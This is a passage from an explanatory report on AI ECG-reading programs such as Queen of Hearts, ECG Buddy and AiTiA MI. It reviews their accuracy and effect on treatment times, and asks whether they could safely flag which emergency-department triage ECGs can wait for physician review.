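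The network's specificity may also be different at triage. Its test patients all had a suspected acute coronary syndrome, their average age was 62, and 22 percent had an OMI. Triage patients with normal readings are younger and much less likely to be having a heart attack. Specificity might be higher in this group because the older software has already removed the ECGs with obvious abnormalities, or lower because many healthy young people have harmless ST elevation. According to the case series, nobody knows how often the network would wrongly call an ECG abnormal.

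Other AI programs have done less well in prospective studies, which enrol patients as they arrive. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of several programs. Sensitivity for heart attacks was 92 percent in the retrospective studies but only 66 percent in the prospective ones. Specificity was 97 percent in the retrospective studies and 93 percent in the prospective ones. Part of the gap may come from differences in the patients, since these programs detect heart attacks without ST elevation much less reliably.

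### Trials of faster treatment

Most studies of AI readers in hospitals test whether they speed up treatment. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a program called ECG Buddy with 1,524 patients at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. On alternating days in 2024, physicians either saw the program's reading as soon as staff recorded the ECG or worked without it.

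The mean time from arrival to the opening of the artery was 40 minutes on AI days and 47 on the other days. For patients with atypical symptoms, the time to the start of the procedure was 42 minutes on AI days and 57 on the other days. The program may have caused some of these differences, but the study was not randomized. Patients on AI days also had fewer chronic illnesses, and 43 percent were in the most urgent triage category, compared with 37 percent on the other days.

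The team measured accuracy on 118 ECGs against an expert panel's readings. The program detected 58 of 60 STEMIs, while physicians working alone detected 41. On the 58 ECGs without a STEMI, the program raised 14 false alarms and the physicians raised nine. The published p-value for this difference, 0.018, can't be right, because five extra false alarms are too few to produce it. At the program's rate, the 4,490 normal readings would lead to about 1,080 false alarms. The actual number would probably be lower, since half of the 118 ECGs showed a STEMI and the other half may not have been typical normal ones.

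Physicians remained responsible for every decision on both kinds of day, so the study did not test deferral. Its patients were also far sicker than those whose ECGs would wait. More than half had a procedure to open an artery, and 17 percent died in hospital.

A randomized trial called ARISE also measured speed. According to the review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, the median time to open the artery was 82 minutes with AI and 96 without, but the comparison involved only 145 patients at a single hospital. In *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection*, the company Powerful Medical says that another randomized trial, DIFOCCULT-3, confirmed the clinical impact of using AI to diagnose OMI. That claim is about finding blocked arteries and doesn't establish that ECGs the program passes can safely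 wait.

The US Food and Drug Administration has approved Queen of Hearts for detecting STEMI and equivalent ECG patterns, according to MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical’s AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026). Powerful Medical says that PMcardio has the CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe. A hospital should check that the approved use of such a program includes deciding which ECGs can wait before using it that way.

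### Using AI to decide which ECGs can wait

Champetier, Lee and colleagues came closer to testing deferral in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (2026). They applied AiTiA MI, a neural network from South Korea that estimates the probability of a heart attack, to the first ECGs of 12,596 patients who had chest discomfort and a troponin test at European emergency departments. The program rules out a heart attack when the estimated probability is below 2 percent, a threshold its developers had already set.

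The program ruled out a heart attack in 2,143 patients (17 percent), but 57 of them were having one. In 32 of the 57, the cause was a mismatch between the heart's need for oxygen and its supply, which seldom calls for emergency catheterization. Only four of the study's roughly 745 OMIs were among these 57 cases.

The program therefore passed 17 percent of all patients but only about 0.5 percent of those with an OMI, so a pass lowered the estimated risk of an OMI by a factor of about 30. The comparable factor for STEMI and a normal reading from the older software was 11. The two estimates come from different patients, and because the program missed only four OMIs, the factor of 30 could be as low as 12. The researchers also could not count OMIs in patients who never had an angiogram.

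The program's sensitivity for all heart attacks was about 97.5 percent, below its developers' target of 99 percent, and lowering the threshold did not reach that target either. For deferral, the shortfall matters less than the missed OMIs, because a waiting patient would still have a troponin test and see a physician. But the program was less accurate in patients who arrived within three hours of the start of their pain, when prompt treatment matters most. Women accounted for 32 of the 57 missed heart attacks but only 36 percent of the patients. The researchers advise caution about that result because the numbers are small.

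Deferral might remove fewer interruptions if a hospital used this program instead of rule-based software. The program passed 17 percent of the patients in the European study, while the older software labeled 45 percent of triage ECGs in Massachusetts normal or otherwise normal. Some of the difference arises because nearly one in five of the European patients was having a heart attack. The researchers ran the program on stored ECGs and the treating physicians never saw its results, so no patient waited because of it.

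A hospital that ran a three-month trial of its deferral policy could also test a second program on the roughly 1,550 ECGs that would have waited. At the specificities Herman and colleagues found, Queen of Hearts would flag between 40 and 100 of them, enough for a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate. Hidden heart attacks are so rare that measuring how many the program detects would require records from many hospitals.
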